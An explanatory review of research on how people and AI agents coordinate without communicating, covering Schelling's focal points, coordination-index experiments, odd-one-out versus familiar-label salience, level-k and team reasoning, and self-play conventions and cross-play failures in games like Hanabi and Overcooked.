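# Human focal points and symmetry-based training in human-AI coordination

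## What is the problem of choosing alike without talking?

In a pure coordination game, players earn a reward only if they choose alike, and every matching choice earns the same reward. In the simplest case, two strangers who cannot talk each pick one option from the same list. Since the 1960s, economists and philosophers have studied how people manage to match. Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when an AI agent has to work with a person or another agent for the first time.

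Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017), in *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, had 100 students at the University of East Anglia play a series of such games. One list held five car makers: Honda, Mercedes, Ford, Ferrari and BMW. Each student had to name one, knowing they would win money only if a randomly drawn partner named the same one. Matching on Ferrari paid the same as matching on Ford. The computer shuffled the list separately for each student, so they could not coordinate by choosing the first one and had only the names to go on.

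### The chance of matching by luck

A player with no reason to prefer any option might pick at random, giving each the same probability. With n options, the chance of a match is then 1/n, whatever the partner does. For the car makers, that is one in five. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten identical levers, where the chance is one in ten. Larger groups do much worse. If four people must all pick the same one of four identical objects, each of the last three has a one-in-four chance of matching the first, so the group has a one-in-64 chance of success.

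Now suppose both players favour some options over others, and each picks option i with probability pᵢ. They match with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ². This sum is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, where it is 1/n, so two players who share even a slight preference match more often than if they picked at random. If both pick Ford with probability 0.6 and each of the other makers with probability 0.1, they match 40% of the time, twice the baseline. They must share the same preference, though, because a player who always picks Ford never matches one who always picks Ferrari.

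### Equilibria, conventions and focal points

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, does not solve this problem. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to dine together at either Luigi's or Fabio's and do not care which. Both going to Luigi's is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Fabio's. Each tossing a fair coin is also an equilibrium, because if one person tosses a coin, the other has a 50% chance of meeting them at either restaurant. The theory allows all three and gives no basis for expecting one over the others.

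People who repeatedly face the same problem usually have a convention, which is one of several workable ways of acting together that each person follows because they expect the others to. In the philosopher David Lewis's standard analysis (1969), everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the rest do. Some other regularity must also have been able to work instead, and all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right in the United States meets these conditions. Conventions need a history, however. In *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990), Haller and Crawford analysed players who meet repeatedly and can use an earlier success as a precedent, which two strangers in a one-off game don't have.

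The options may still have labels. A label is a name, colour, position or other mark on an option that does not affect the payoff. An option's salience is how much it stands out to a person, and a focal point is an option on which people's expectations converge because it stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of a focal point in 1960. He asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York without having arranged it, and most answered noon at Grand Central Station. A motor-racing fan may find Ferrari the obvious answer, but it becomes a focal point only if the fan can expect the partner to find it obvious too, and to expect the same of the fan.

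### Equal treatment or shared labels

If a country where everyone drives on the left were reflected in a mirror, along with its roads, signs and steering wheels, everyone would drive on the right and the same journeys would be safe. The reflection is an example of a symmetry, a relabelling of a task that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Because this symmetry swaps left and right, nothing in the task favours either side, but drivers still have to choose one. Treating two options differently when a symmetry maps one to the other is called symmetry breaking, and it does no harm as long as everyone breaks the symmetry in the same direction.

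Strangers cannot count on that, and one school of thought concludes that they should treat equivalent options equally. In *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008) imagine a player who asks a consultant how to choose among four identical objects. The consultant labels them A, B, C and D, but the labels depend on which object she happened to start with. If the partner's consultant started with a different one, "Pick A" would send the two players to different objects. The only advice that does not depend on the labelling is to pick each object with probability one quarter. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics turn this into an axiom, the equal treatment of symmetric strategies, and connect it with Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which gives possibilities the same weight when there are no grounds for favouring one over another. Under John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's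 general theory of equilibrium selection (1988), the two diners must likewise each randomise between the restaurants.

Schelling and Lewis held that people choose whichever option's label stands out. The clearest evidence is that people often do converge on one option, which Harsanyi and Selten's theory cannot explain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that an option's salience gives nobody a reason to choose it unless others will choose it too, and Brian Skyrms asked how it could become common knowledge that they will. These objections challenge salience as a complete account of rational choice, but they have less force against it as a description of what people do, which is what an agent with a human partner needs. If most people say Ford, the agent does best to say Ford too, even if their reasons are weak.

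The two positions are also more similar than they seem. If one of the four objects is replaced with a visibly different one, a consultant can refer to it in a way the other consultant will understand. Three pieces of advice then satisfy Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's axioms in the two-player game: take the odd object (the players always match), pick evenly among the other three (they match a third of the time), or pick evenly among all four (they match a quarter of the time). If both players also accept the rule of following the advice with the highest payoff, they will take the odd object, even if neither has seen such objects before.

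With two objects of one kind and two of another, players can no longer coordinate by choosing the rarer kind. If both know that people generally rank one kind above the other, they can choose only from that kind and match half the time. Otherwise they match a quarter of the time. Much of the dispute is therefore about which labels two players can assume they both notice and rank the same way.

### When the players are trained programs

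Many AI agents acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to increase its reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. In tasks with several players, agents often train by self-play, practising with copies of themselves or with a fixed training partner.

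Self-play works well for two-player contests such as chess because, as *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains, different equilibria are interchangeable when one side's gain is the other's loss. An agent that has learned its half of any equilibrium keeps its guaranteed result against every opponent. In a cooperative game, the two halves have to be compatible. Suppose two copies of an agent are rewarded for pulling the same one of ten identical levers. They start by pulling at random, happen to match on lever 7, and pull it more often after each reward, until they pull nothing else and score perfectly. In a second run of the same program, the copies settle on lever 2. An agent from the first run will never match an agent from the second. Over many runs, about one in ten pairs of agents from different runs will agree, which is the 1/n baseline again, even though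 every agent scores perfectly with its own partner.

Researchers expose this failure with cross-play, in which they test agents with partners they didn't train with. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to repeat the training from several random starting points and record every pairing's score in a grid. The average along the diagonal, where each policy plays with its own training partner, is the self-play score. The average of the other entries is the cross-play score. A large difference between the two suggests that the agents depend on arbitrary conventions.

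The difference can be large. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver dishes together. In one kitchen, self-play agents averaged 172 with their training partners and 36 with partners from other runs. In another, the averages were 145 and −81. Newer methods can close the gap. When the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote policies for the first kitchen as code and revised them after observing games between copies of the same policy, the averages were 198 and 197. These scores come from programs playing with other programs, and Chirra and colleagues treat good cross-play between runs as necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers.

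The wider aim is zero-shot coordination, which means playing well at the first meeting with a separately trained partner, having agreed at most on a general training method. Hu and colleagues motivate it with car firms whose self-driving vehicles will meet in unforeseen traffic situations. The firms can agree on how to train the cars, but not on what each car will do in every situation. Each firm's engineers would also write their own code, so pairing agents from repeated runs of a single program is a fairly easy test. Wolski and colleagues checked how much differences in code matter for Other-Play, a training method that pairs an agent with randomly relabelled versions of its own policy. Across eleven variants of the code, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants. This is effectively no difference, though the result comes from only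 one game.

Human partners have not agreed to any training method, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) classifies coordination with people as ad-hoc teamplay, where teammates may have acquired their habits in any way. Success at zero-shot coordination carries over to people only to the extent that they break ties the way the training method does.

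Most of this work uses a formal model called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which describes a team task that unfolds in steps. At each step, each team member sees only part of the world's state and chooses an action based on its own past observations and actions. The state and the combined actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and the team receives one shared reward. The members aim to maximise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

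A description of this kind keeps only what affects observations, rewards and the course of events, so it omits the fact that Grand Central is famous. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this by defining zero-shot coordination as the special case of Schelling's problem in which the players share no meaningful labels. Equal treatment is hard to argue with in that setting, but as *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out, when several options remain symmetric, removing arbitrary conventions does not determine which of them the agents should converge on.

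### Hanabi

Researchers test many of these ideas on Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players that Bard and colleagues proposed as a challenge for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. With two or three players everyone holds five cards, and with more players four. Players see all their teammates' cards but not their own. On each turn a player does one of three things:

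- Give a hint. The player names one colour or one rank and points out every card in a teammate's hand that matches it, of which there must be at least one. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card. This recovers one token, and the player draws a replacement.
- Play a card. If it is the next one in its colour, it joins the stack. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

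Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after somebody draws the last card. Each card in a stack scores a point, so the maximum is 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero, although some researchers count the cards it played.

To identify a card, a player needs to know both its colour and its rank. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. That is too few to fully identify all 25 cards the team wants to play, so players infer more from a hint than its literal content. Suppose that no red card has been played yet and a player learns only that one of her cards is red. The hint doesn't tell her the rank, but her teammate can see the card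 and chose to use a scarce token on it, most likely because it is a 1 and can be played now. Bard and colleagues report that even beginners reason like this in their first game.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured this effect in *The Convention Gap*, using 9,017 plays from games between people on hanab.live. They computed how likely each play was to fail if hints carried only their literal content. The actual failure rate was 26 percentage points lower. Teammates who tend to hint at playable cards would produce some of that difference even without an agreed code. The site's players also have a published system of conventions, so they probably rely on agreed meanings more than casual players do.

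Other extra meanings depend only on agreement between the partners. The rules treat the five colours alike, so exchanging red and blue throughout the deck is a symmetry of the game. Two partners can decide that a red hint means "play your newest card" and a blue hint means "discard your oldest". Another pair can adopt the reverse and do equally well. Self-play agents often develop specialised codes like these, and the best self-play methods average 24.61 points out of 25, according to Dizdarević and colleagues. But if a player from the first pair gives a red hint to a player from the second, the partner will discard a card instead of playing one.

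## How often do people pick the same option as a stranger?

When every match pays the same, people usually pick the same option as a stranger more often than chance would predict, but almost never every time. The rate varies widely by question, and much of the advantage over chance disappears when the two players prefer different matches.

### Schelling's informal questions

The earliest evidence comes from puzzles that Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book first published in 1960, tried on what he called an "unscientific sample of respondents". In one, two partners won a prize if both named the same side of a coin. Heads got 36 votes and tails 6, so two respondents drawn at random would have matched 75% of the time, compared with 50% for people who choose at random. Other puzzles offered more options:

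- From a row of six numbers, 37 of 41 people circled one of the first three, with 7 slightly ahead of 100 and 13 in third place.
- In a four-by-four grid of squares, 24 of 41 people ticked the upper left corner, and 14 of the other 17 ticked a square on the same diagonal.
- When people could write any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1.
- When they could name any sum of money, and would receive it if everyone named the same sum, 12 of 41 chose $1,000,000. All but three chose a power of ten.
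- When they had to divide $100 between two piles in the same way as a partner, 36 of 41 divided it equally.

In the grid, random ticks would match one time in 16, while Schelling's respondents would have matched at least a third of the time.

Schelling put his New York question to people in New Haven, Connecticut, which may have helped make Grand Central Station the most common answer. In a 2005 interview with Region Focus, the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, he said that many of his respondents were students. He explained that most students in New England then attended single-sex colleges, so couples needed somewhere to meet, and the clock at the station's information desk was a familiar spot. People from another city or decade might have agreed just as often on a different place.

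A landmark is much less useful as a meeting point if there are several like it. Schelling also tried different versions of a map on which two parachutists had to find each other. When the map showed one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and would all have met. The four who chose crossroads picked four different ones.

### The coordination index

These informal trials don't show how often people would agree without trying to. Friends with similar tastes will sometimes name the same flower by accident. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, dealt with this by giving the same questions to two groups. One group simply answered them, while the other tried to give the same answer as a partner.

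To compare the groups, they used a coordination index, which is the probability that two people drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If n people answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

c = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where the sum runs over all the options. The top line counts the pairs of people who agree and the bottom line counts all the pairs, with each pair counted once in each order. Suppose ten people choose from five options, and they split 6, 3 and 1, with nobody choosing the last two. The agreeing pairs number 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36, out of 10 × 9 = 90, so the index is 0.4. Adding up the squared shares would give 0.46, because that calculation allows the same person to be drawn twice and to agree with themselves.

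An index of 0.4 is better than chance with five options but worse than chance with two. Researchers therefore often multiply the index by the number of options, as *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) does. With five options, the normalised index is 2, meaning that people match twice as often as they would by choosing at random. A value of 1 means they do no better than chance, and a small group that splits evenly scores slightly below 1. Researchers also use the index to score language models.

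The index has two limitations for anyone designing a partner for people. It measures how much a group agrees, not which option the group agrees on, so two groups can each score 1 and still never match each other. It also understates how well an informed partner could do. In the example, group members match each other 40% of the time, but a partner who always picks the group's most popular option matches them 60% of the time.

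*Focal Points*, Janssen's 1997 survey of the early research, reports some of Mehta and colleagues' results. Among people trying to match, the index was 0.80 when they had to name a car manufacturer, 0.79 for a mountain and 0.51 for a year. People who were only answering the questions matched much less often, so shared taste cannot explain all of the agreement. Schelling had seen the same pattern with numbers. People who only had to write one down gave a wide variety, and 1 was a very common answer only when they had to agree.

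Gneezy and Rottenstreich's experiment shows the size of this effect. Students in San Diego chose between James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, two little-known American presidents, and the Chinese city of Tianjin. Tianjin was picked by 48% of students when they could choose whichever option they liked, and by 64% when they could earn $5 by matching a partner. The normalised index rose from 1.07 to 1.41, equivalent to a rise in the matching rate from 36% to 47%.

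In a second paper from 1994, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tried to predict what people would choose, since it is easy to call an option salient after everyone has chosen it. They used ten assignment games, in which players had to allocate a set of objects in the same way, and proposed three rules that people might follow. According to Janssen, the rules gave a prediction in eight of the games, and the predicted answer was the most common in seven. Players matched almost as often in the other two games, so they had evidently found something to agree on that the experimenters had not thought of. The index never reached 1 in any game, so any explanation of people's success must also account for regular failures.

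### Open questions and closed lists

An open question, such as "name any flower", allows any answer, while a closed list offers only a few options. Open questions ought to be harder, because there are more ways to disagree. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues tested this with the students who had to match on car makers. Each student answered eight of the 16 categories as open questions and the other eight as lists of five options. The lists contained the most common answers to the open questions in a pilot study.

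The open questions produced more matching in six categories and less in one, with no clear difference in the other nine. The evidence for an advantage is modest, since four of the six differences were significant only at the 10% level. Averaged over all 16 categories, the index was 0.45 for open questions and 0.41 for lists. The lists certainly did not help, though, and in several categories they changed the most popular answer:

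| Category | Top answer, open question | Index | Top answer, list of five | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | Football | 0.85 | Football | 0.65 |
| Fast food chains | McDonald's | 0.71 | McDonald's | 0.61 |
| Flowers | Rose | 0.53 | Rose | 0.35 |
| Car makers | Ford | 0.42 | Ferrari | 0.33 |
| Drinks | Coke | 0.25 | Beer | 0.23 |
| Metals | Iron | 0.24 | Gold | 0.57 |
| Positive numbers | 1 | 0.18 | 10 | 0.27 |

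The lists helped so little partly because people gave few different answers even when the questions were open. About 50 students answered each open question, and together they gave fewer than seven different answers on average. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also found signs that people choose by different rules when they see a list. An agent that had learned from open questions to say Ford would therefore choose badly if its partner was looking at a list that included Ferrari.

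With some lists, people match no more often than they would by chance. When Gneezy and Rottenstreich replaced the obscure options with famous ones (Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai), the normalised index fell to 0.98. Students could easily see that the city was the odd one out, since 92% of another group chose Shanghai when paid to match on whichever option was different from the rest. But only 38% chose it when the task was simply to match.

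### Does it help to know the partner?

Most of these experiments paired strangers. Friends know more about each other, which could give them extra clues or extra ways to disagree. In *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant*, Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021) studied 308 officer candidates in the Swiss Army who had spent four weeks living and training in classes of about 25. Each received a booklet with a photograph of their partner, who was either a classmate or someone they had probably never met. They played three open games, in which they wrote down a number, a year and a Swiss town, and three closed games, in which they chose a slice of a pie chart.

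Closeness made no clear difference when candidates had to name a number or a town. When they had to name a year, it raised the matching rate from 24% to 43% in the first of two intakes but had no effect in the second. Closeness lowered the matching rate in the pie game where all slices paid the same and one slice was white and sat at the bottom. In the first intake, candidates matched 52% of the time with unfamiliar partners and 40% with classmates, against 33% by chance.

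Gächter and colleagues probably understate the benefit of friendship because of how they calculated these rates. They compared each candidate's answer with those of others in the same condition, excluding the candidate's actual partner. If two friends from Lugano had both written "Lugano", they would have won the money, but their answers would have counted as mismatches with everyone who wrote "Bern". The results are better evidence of whether friends lean towards widely shared answers than of how often they match each other.

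Talking to someone other than the partner seems to help people coordinate. *Groups outperform individuals in tacit coordination by using consensual and disjunctive salience* (Chartier and Abele, 2017) reports three experiments in which groups that discussed the choice among themselves matched other groups more often than individuals matched other individuals.

### When the players prefer different matches

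Schelling expected focal points to work even when the players' interests partly conflict, as long as both would rather match than not. In one of his puzzles, player A received $3 and player B $2 if both chose heads, and the amounts were reversed for tails. Of the 22 A's, 16 chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 B's, so a random pair would have matched 58% of the time. If everyone had tried for the $3, no pair would have matched. In a three-player version, each player had one of the letters A, B and C, and all three had to write the letters in the same order. Players whose letters came earlier received more money. Of the 40 people, 33 chose alphabetical order, including 14 of the 16 who held the letter C and would earn least from it.

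Controlled experiments have been much less encouraging. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs choose between two options, labelled X and Y. When every match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, which implies a matching rate of 64%. In the other versions, one option gave the first player slightly or much more than the second, and the other option did the reverse. The lower payment was always $5. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, give the results:

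| Payments for a match | Share choosing X | Expected matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to push the match rate below 50%, the rate two people would get by tossing coins. A rate below 50% means that most players in one role chose X and most in the other chose Y. If three-quarters of first players choose X and three-quarters of second players choose Y, for example, they match only 37.5% of the time. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more. When it was $5.10, the players who would earn more from X were less likely to choose it than the players in the other role, which also kept the match rate below 50%.

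Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the size of the payments and found that higher stakes made people match on the salient label more often when the payments were equal, but did not change the matching rate when they were unequal.

Payments can draw attention away from a label even when players' interests don't conflict. In two of the pie games in the Swiss Army experiment, the white slice paid less than the others, and candidates with unfamiliar partners matched at about the chance rate of one in three. Payments can also create a focal point. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Faillo and colleagues with three unlabelled options. Two paid one player 10 and the other 9, with a different player favoured in each, and the third paid both players 9. Players chose the equal option 69% of the time. When it was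 changed to pay 9 and 8, under 6% chose it, even though it still differed from the other two.

Labels work better in games that resemble real bargaining. Isoni and colleagues showed two players a table with two discs on it. Each player separately claimed discs and earned the discs' value, unless both players claimed the same one. If one disc lay near each player, taking the nearer one was an obvious way to avoid a clash. Earlier experiments of this type had found that such positions help even when both players prefer the same disc, though less than when the discs are equally valuable.

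Isoni and colleagues suspected that laboratory games exaggerate the problem by telling players exactly what is at stake for each side, so they tried hiding the values. When players knew only their own values, they matched no more often than when they could see the conflict. They seemed unable to ignore what they knew, even though it could not help them coordinate. When neither player knew any exact values, the positions of the discs helped more, but still less than in games without a conflict.

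Singling out one player can also help a pair coordinate when the two prefer different matches. The review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng describes a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which a match paid one player 600 points and the other 200. Pairs reached one player's preferred match 19% of the time. When that player moved first, they reached it 62% of the time, even though the other player could not see the move.

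Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, tested whether a more conspicuous label could offset the effect of unequal payments. They showed 210 people pies with one red slice and one, two, six or ten white slices. In games with a conflict of interest, one white slice paid one player more, and every other slice, including the red one, paid the other player more. The gap between the two payments ranged from £0.10 to £9. People chose the red slice about 20% more often when there were ten white slices than when there was one, both with and without a conflict. They still chose it less often when there was a conflict, and the extra slices made little difference in most games where the options also differed in total value or in how unequal the payments were.

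In a second experiment, 98 people saw all four kinds of pie. They chose the red slice more often than the first group did in almost every game, and about as often in the two-slice pie as in the 11-slice one. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that people noticed how useful the red slice was in the pies where it stood out most, then kept choosing it in pies where it stood out less.

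## Do people look for the odd one out or for the familiar label?

A red slice in a white pie and the name Ford in a list of car makers can both become focal points, but for different reasons. The red slice has structural uniqueness: it is the one option that differs from the rest, whatever its label. If someone painted it white and the other slices red, it would still be the odd one out. Ford has label salience, which means people choose it because the name is familiar, popular or the first that comes to mind. If Ford and Honda swapped names, most of these people would choose the option now called Ford.

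The odd one out and the familiar label can conflict within a single list. An experiment in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* (Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, 2014) used the words "rude", "polite", "honest" and "friendly". Someone who just had to pick a word would probably pick a pleasant one, but "rude" is the odd one out because the other three are compliments. A player trying to match a stranger has to guess whether the stranger will choose a pleasant word or the odd one out.

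A player needs to know some English to see that "rude" is different, but anyone can find the odd one out among three As and a B. Someone who treats options equally unless the structure of the task separates them would therefore choose the B. The same person would have to choose at random between heads and tails, whereas most of Schelling's respondents chose heads.

### Which attributes do players notice?

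In the economist Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory, a player can use a difference between options only if she notices it. A player's frame is the set of attributes she thinks about when she looks at the options. If two options have the same attributes in her frame, she can only pick between them at random.

Sitzia and Zheng (2019), in *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points*, retell an example from Bacharach (1993). Two people each secretly mark one of 20 wooden blocks and win money if they mark the same one. Two blocks are red and 18 are yellow. On closer inspection, one yellow block has a wavy grain, while all the others have a straight grain.

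A player who notices nothing marks a block at random and matches a similar partner one time in 20. A player who notices the colours can also choose to mark a yellow block or a red one. Two players match one time in 18 if both choose yellow, but half the time if both choose red, because red blocks are rarer.

A player who also notices the grain has a harder decision. Marking the wavy block guarantees a match if her partner has noticed the grain too and reasons the same way. If he has missed it, he will mark a red block and they will both lose. Let p be the probability that he has noticed. Her chance of matching is p if players who see the grain act on it, and one half if everyone sticks to red, so she does better with the wavy block only if p is more than one half. With three red blocks instead of two, the threshold would fall to one third.

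Bacharach's variable frame theory describes a trade-off between how rare a feature is and how likely the partner is to notice it. Bacharach and Bernasconi tested the theory experimentally in *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (1997) and confirmed most of its claims, including the trade-off.

Some unique options are hard to spot even when players can see all the information. Blume and Gneezy (2010) gave players a two-sided disc with five sectors, two black and three white, arranged so that one white sector lay between the two black ones. That sector stays between the black ones however the disc is turned or flipped. Flipping the disc can swap the two black sectors, so players who choose black can expect to match only half the time. Sitzia and Zheng report that players matched more often than they would have by choosing at random, but that the difficulty of finding the distinct sector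 limited their success.

Sitzia and Zheng used the same disc to compare individuals with groups of two, and the groups did better. Players who chose the distinct sector also coordinated more often in other games where the players' interests conflicted slightly. Schelling had described finding a focal point as more a matter of imagination than of logic, but Sitzia and Zheng suggest that logic may matter more. Their result is consistent with players reasoning from structure, although many people evidently need help to reason that far.

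### Two ways to reason about a partner

Players who notice a difference also need a reason to expect their partner to act on it. Level-k theory supplies one by starting from level-0 players, who choose whatever appeals to them without thinking about their partner. Level-1 players choose the best reply to level 0, level-2 players the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, each player replies to a mixture of all the lower levels.

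Suppose 40% of level-0 players would pick "friendly", 30% "honest", 20% "polite" and 10% "rude". A level-1 player who wants to match one of them says "friendly". A level-2 player expects level-1 players to say "friendly" and so says it too, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. In a pure coordination game, the theory therefore predicts that players above level 0 will converge on the odd one out only if it is the label level-0 players pick most often.

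In team reasoning, each player asks what the two of them should do, rather than what her partner will do. She works out which rule would earn the pair the most if both followed it, and then follows it herself. If both players just chose the word they liked, with the percentages above, they would match 30% of the time. If both looked for the odd one out, and each had an 80% chance of settling on "rude", they would match at least 64% of the time. Team reasoners would therefore say "rude", even though it is the word people are least likely to pick.

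Taking the pair's point of view can also change the answer in the block game. The player who noticed the wavy grain compared p with one half, but a rule for the pair must also cover cases where only her partner notices it. If every player who sees the grain marks the wavy block, and everyone else marks a red one, the pair matches with probability p² + (1 − p)²/2. This is more than one half only if p is more than two-thirds. If p is 0.6, a player who has seen the grain improves her own chances by relying on it, but the pair would have done better if both players always marked a red block.

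Team reasoning is close to the equal-treatment approach, since both are ways to find the best rule that two players could follow without a prior agreement. But the equal-treatment approach relies only on the structure of the task, while a team reasoner can also use a rule like "choose the most famous name" if she thinks both players know which name that is.

### The Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments

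It is hard to tell the two theories apart from coordination games alone, because a popular answer is often also the best one for the pair to aim at. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining focal points*, therefore compared people who faced the same options with different instructions:

- Pickers simply picked an option.
- Guessers tried to guess what a picker had picked.
- Coordinators tried to choose the same option as another coordinator.

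If people coordinate by predicting what others would pick, as in cognitive hierarchy theory, people trying to match a partner should favour the same options as people guessing what someone else picked. Team reasoners may pass over the option people pick most often when they have no one to match, if another option gives the pair a better rule for coordinating.

Bardsley and colleagues ran one experiment in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham. The Amsterdam results strongly supported team reasoning, because coordinators tended to converge on the odd one out even when people who were picking without trying to coordinate preferred something else. The Nottingham choices fitted cognitive hierarchy theory better.

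The experiments also included games with unequal payments, which separate the theories in another way. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) describes a typical example, in which players chose among five options. Matching on any of the first four paid each player 10, and matching on the fifth paid each 9. Bardsley and colleagues gave the options different labels that were hard to put into words, so that players could not easily use the labels.

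A level-1 player who expects her partner to choose at random prefers any of the 10s, because a one-in-five chance of 10 is worth 2 and a one-in-five chance of 9 is worth 1.8. A level-2 player expects her partner to choose one of the 10s and does the same. But the players cannot agree on which 10 to choose, so two people who follow this reasoning match only a quarter of the time and earn 2.5 on average. If both choose the 9, they earn 9 for certain. Players who use team reasoning, or who treat equivalent options equally, would choose the 9.

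Large majorities in Amsterdam chose the 9. In Nottingham, players chose all five options about equally often, which neither theory predicts.

The most likely explanation for the difference is the other games participants played. Both experiments mixed games with unequal payments among pure coordination games, but they used different labels in the pure coordination games. In Amsterdam, the focal points in those games were odd ones out. Bardsley and colleagues speculate that this put players in the habit of looking for whatever was unique, and that they then noticed the 9 was the only payment of its kind. Players in Nottingham had less practice at this. Drawing on a questionnaire they also gave participants, Bardsley and colleagues concluded that people reason differently in different contexts.

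Because the two experiments differed in both place and labels, they cannot settle the question by themselves. But Hargreaves Heap and colleagues later found that very large numbers of English students chose the odd one out, so a difference between Dutch and British students is an unlikely explanation.

### Is the odd one out attractive in itself?

In the experiment by Hargreaves Heap and colleagues, 80 students at the University of East Anglia played coordination games with rows of four or eight boxes, each containing a word, symbol or picture. The computer shuffled the boxes for each pair but showed both partners the same order. One box in each row was meant to be the odd one out. Partners who chose the same box earned £5 each.

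Coordinators chose the odd box 79% of the time when there were four boxes and 76% of the time when there were eight. They chose it most reliably when the other boxes were all identical. With eight boxes, they did so about 90% of the time in these games, compared with about 70% when all the boxes were different and players had to work out which one didn't belong. So people's choices are closest to those implied by equal treatment when one option is indisputably unique.

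The meaning of the label still mattered. In the eight-box games, coordinators chose the odd option 87% of the time when it was more pleasant than the others, but only 57% when it was less pleasant. Players who cared only about uniqueness would have chosen it equally often in both cases.

In one four-box game, the experimenters intended Kabul to be the odd one out. Of the 40 coordinators, 17 chose Venice, 10 chose Kabul and 10 chose Madagascar. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues think many players did not see Kabul as the odd one out. Madagascar could also seem odd, for example, because it is not a city. When options differ in several ways, players can disagree about which is unique, and more of them may then choose a well-liked name.

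A level-k theorist could still explain the general pattern by assuming that level-0 players are drawn to whatever is odd. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues tested this with the same boxes in games with other aims. In a discoordination game, both players win if they choose different boxes. In a hide-and-seek game, which another 200 students played, the seeker wins if both players choose the same box, and the hider wins otherwise. Level-0 players ignore the aim of the game, so they should be equally drawn to the odd box in every role.

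Their preference should then affect players at higher levels. At level 1, seekers look in the odd box, while hiders and discoordinators avoid it. At level 2, discoordinators expect others to avoid the odd box, so only they choose it. At level 3, only hiders choose it, and at level 4 all three roles do. So for any mix of levels, the odd box should get at least a third of the choices, averaged over the three roles.

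The odd box got 22% of choices with four boxes and 16% with eight. Allowing for mistakes lowers the predicted minimum to 31% and 28%, still well above the observed rates. In their first round of games, hiders chose the odd box 15% of the time with four boxes and 9% with eight, less often than chance. People who want to match a partner seem to choose the odd option because it helps them match, not because it attracts them regardless of their goal.

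Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri had earlier fitted a level-k model to data from hide-and-seek games and found a good fit. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues reply that the model was too flexible for the fit to be strong evidence, since plausible versions of it could have produced seven of the 18 patterns that the data could have shown. Crawford defended the approach in *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k thinking in games with Non-neutral frames* (2018). One could argue that level 0 represents a player's first guess about how others will respond to a particular game, and that people may well make different guesses about hiders and coordinators. That would save the theory, but researchers would then need a new assumption about level 0 for each type of game.

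Measuring salience directly has not solved this problem. Wolff (2017) measured which options people found salient in six experiments, but the standard level-k model could not explain behaviour in hide-and-seek games with any of these measures. When Wolff changed the model so that players follow salience if the payoffs are equal, it fitted hide-and-seek well but still failed in a discoordination game. In another paper, Wolff (2017) proposes that players try several methods in order. They use team reasoning if it gives an answer. If it doesn't, they fall back on personal preference and choose a "lucky number" that they would pick in a lottery, and if they have none, they choose at random. This sequence fits data from coordination, discoordination and hide-and-seek games.

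### How much will people give up for a unique option?

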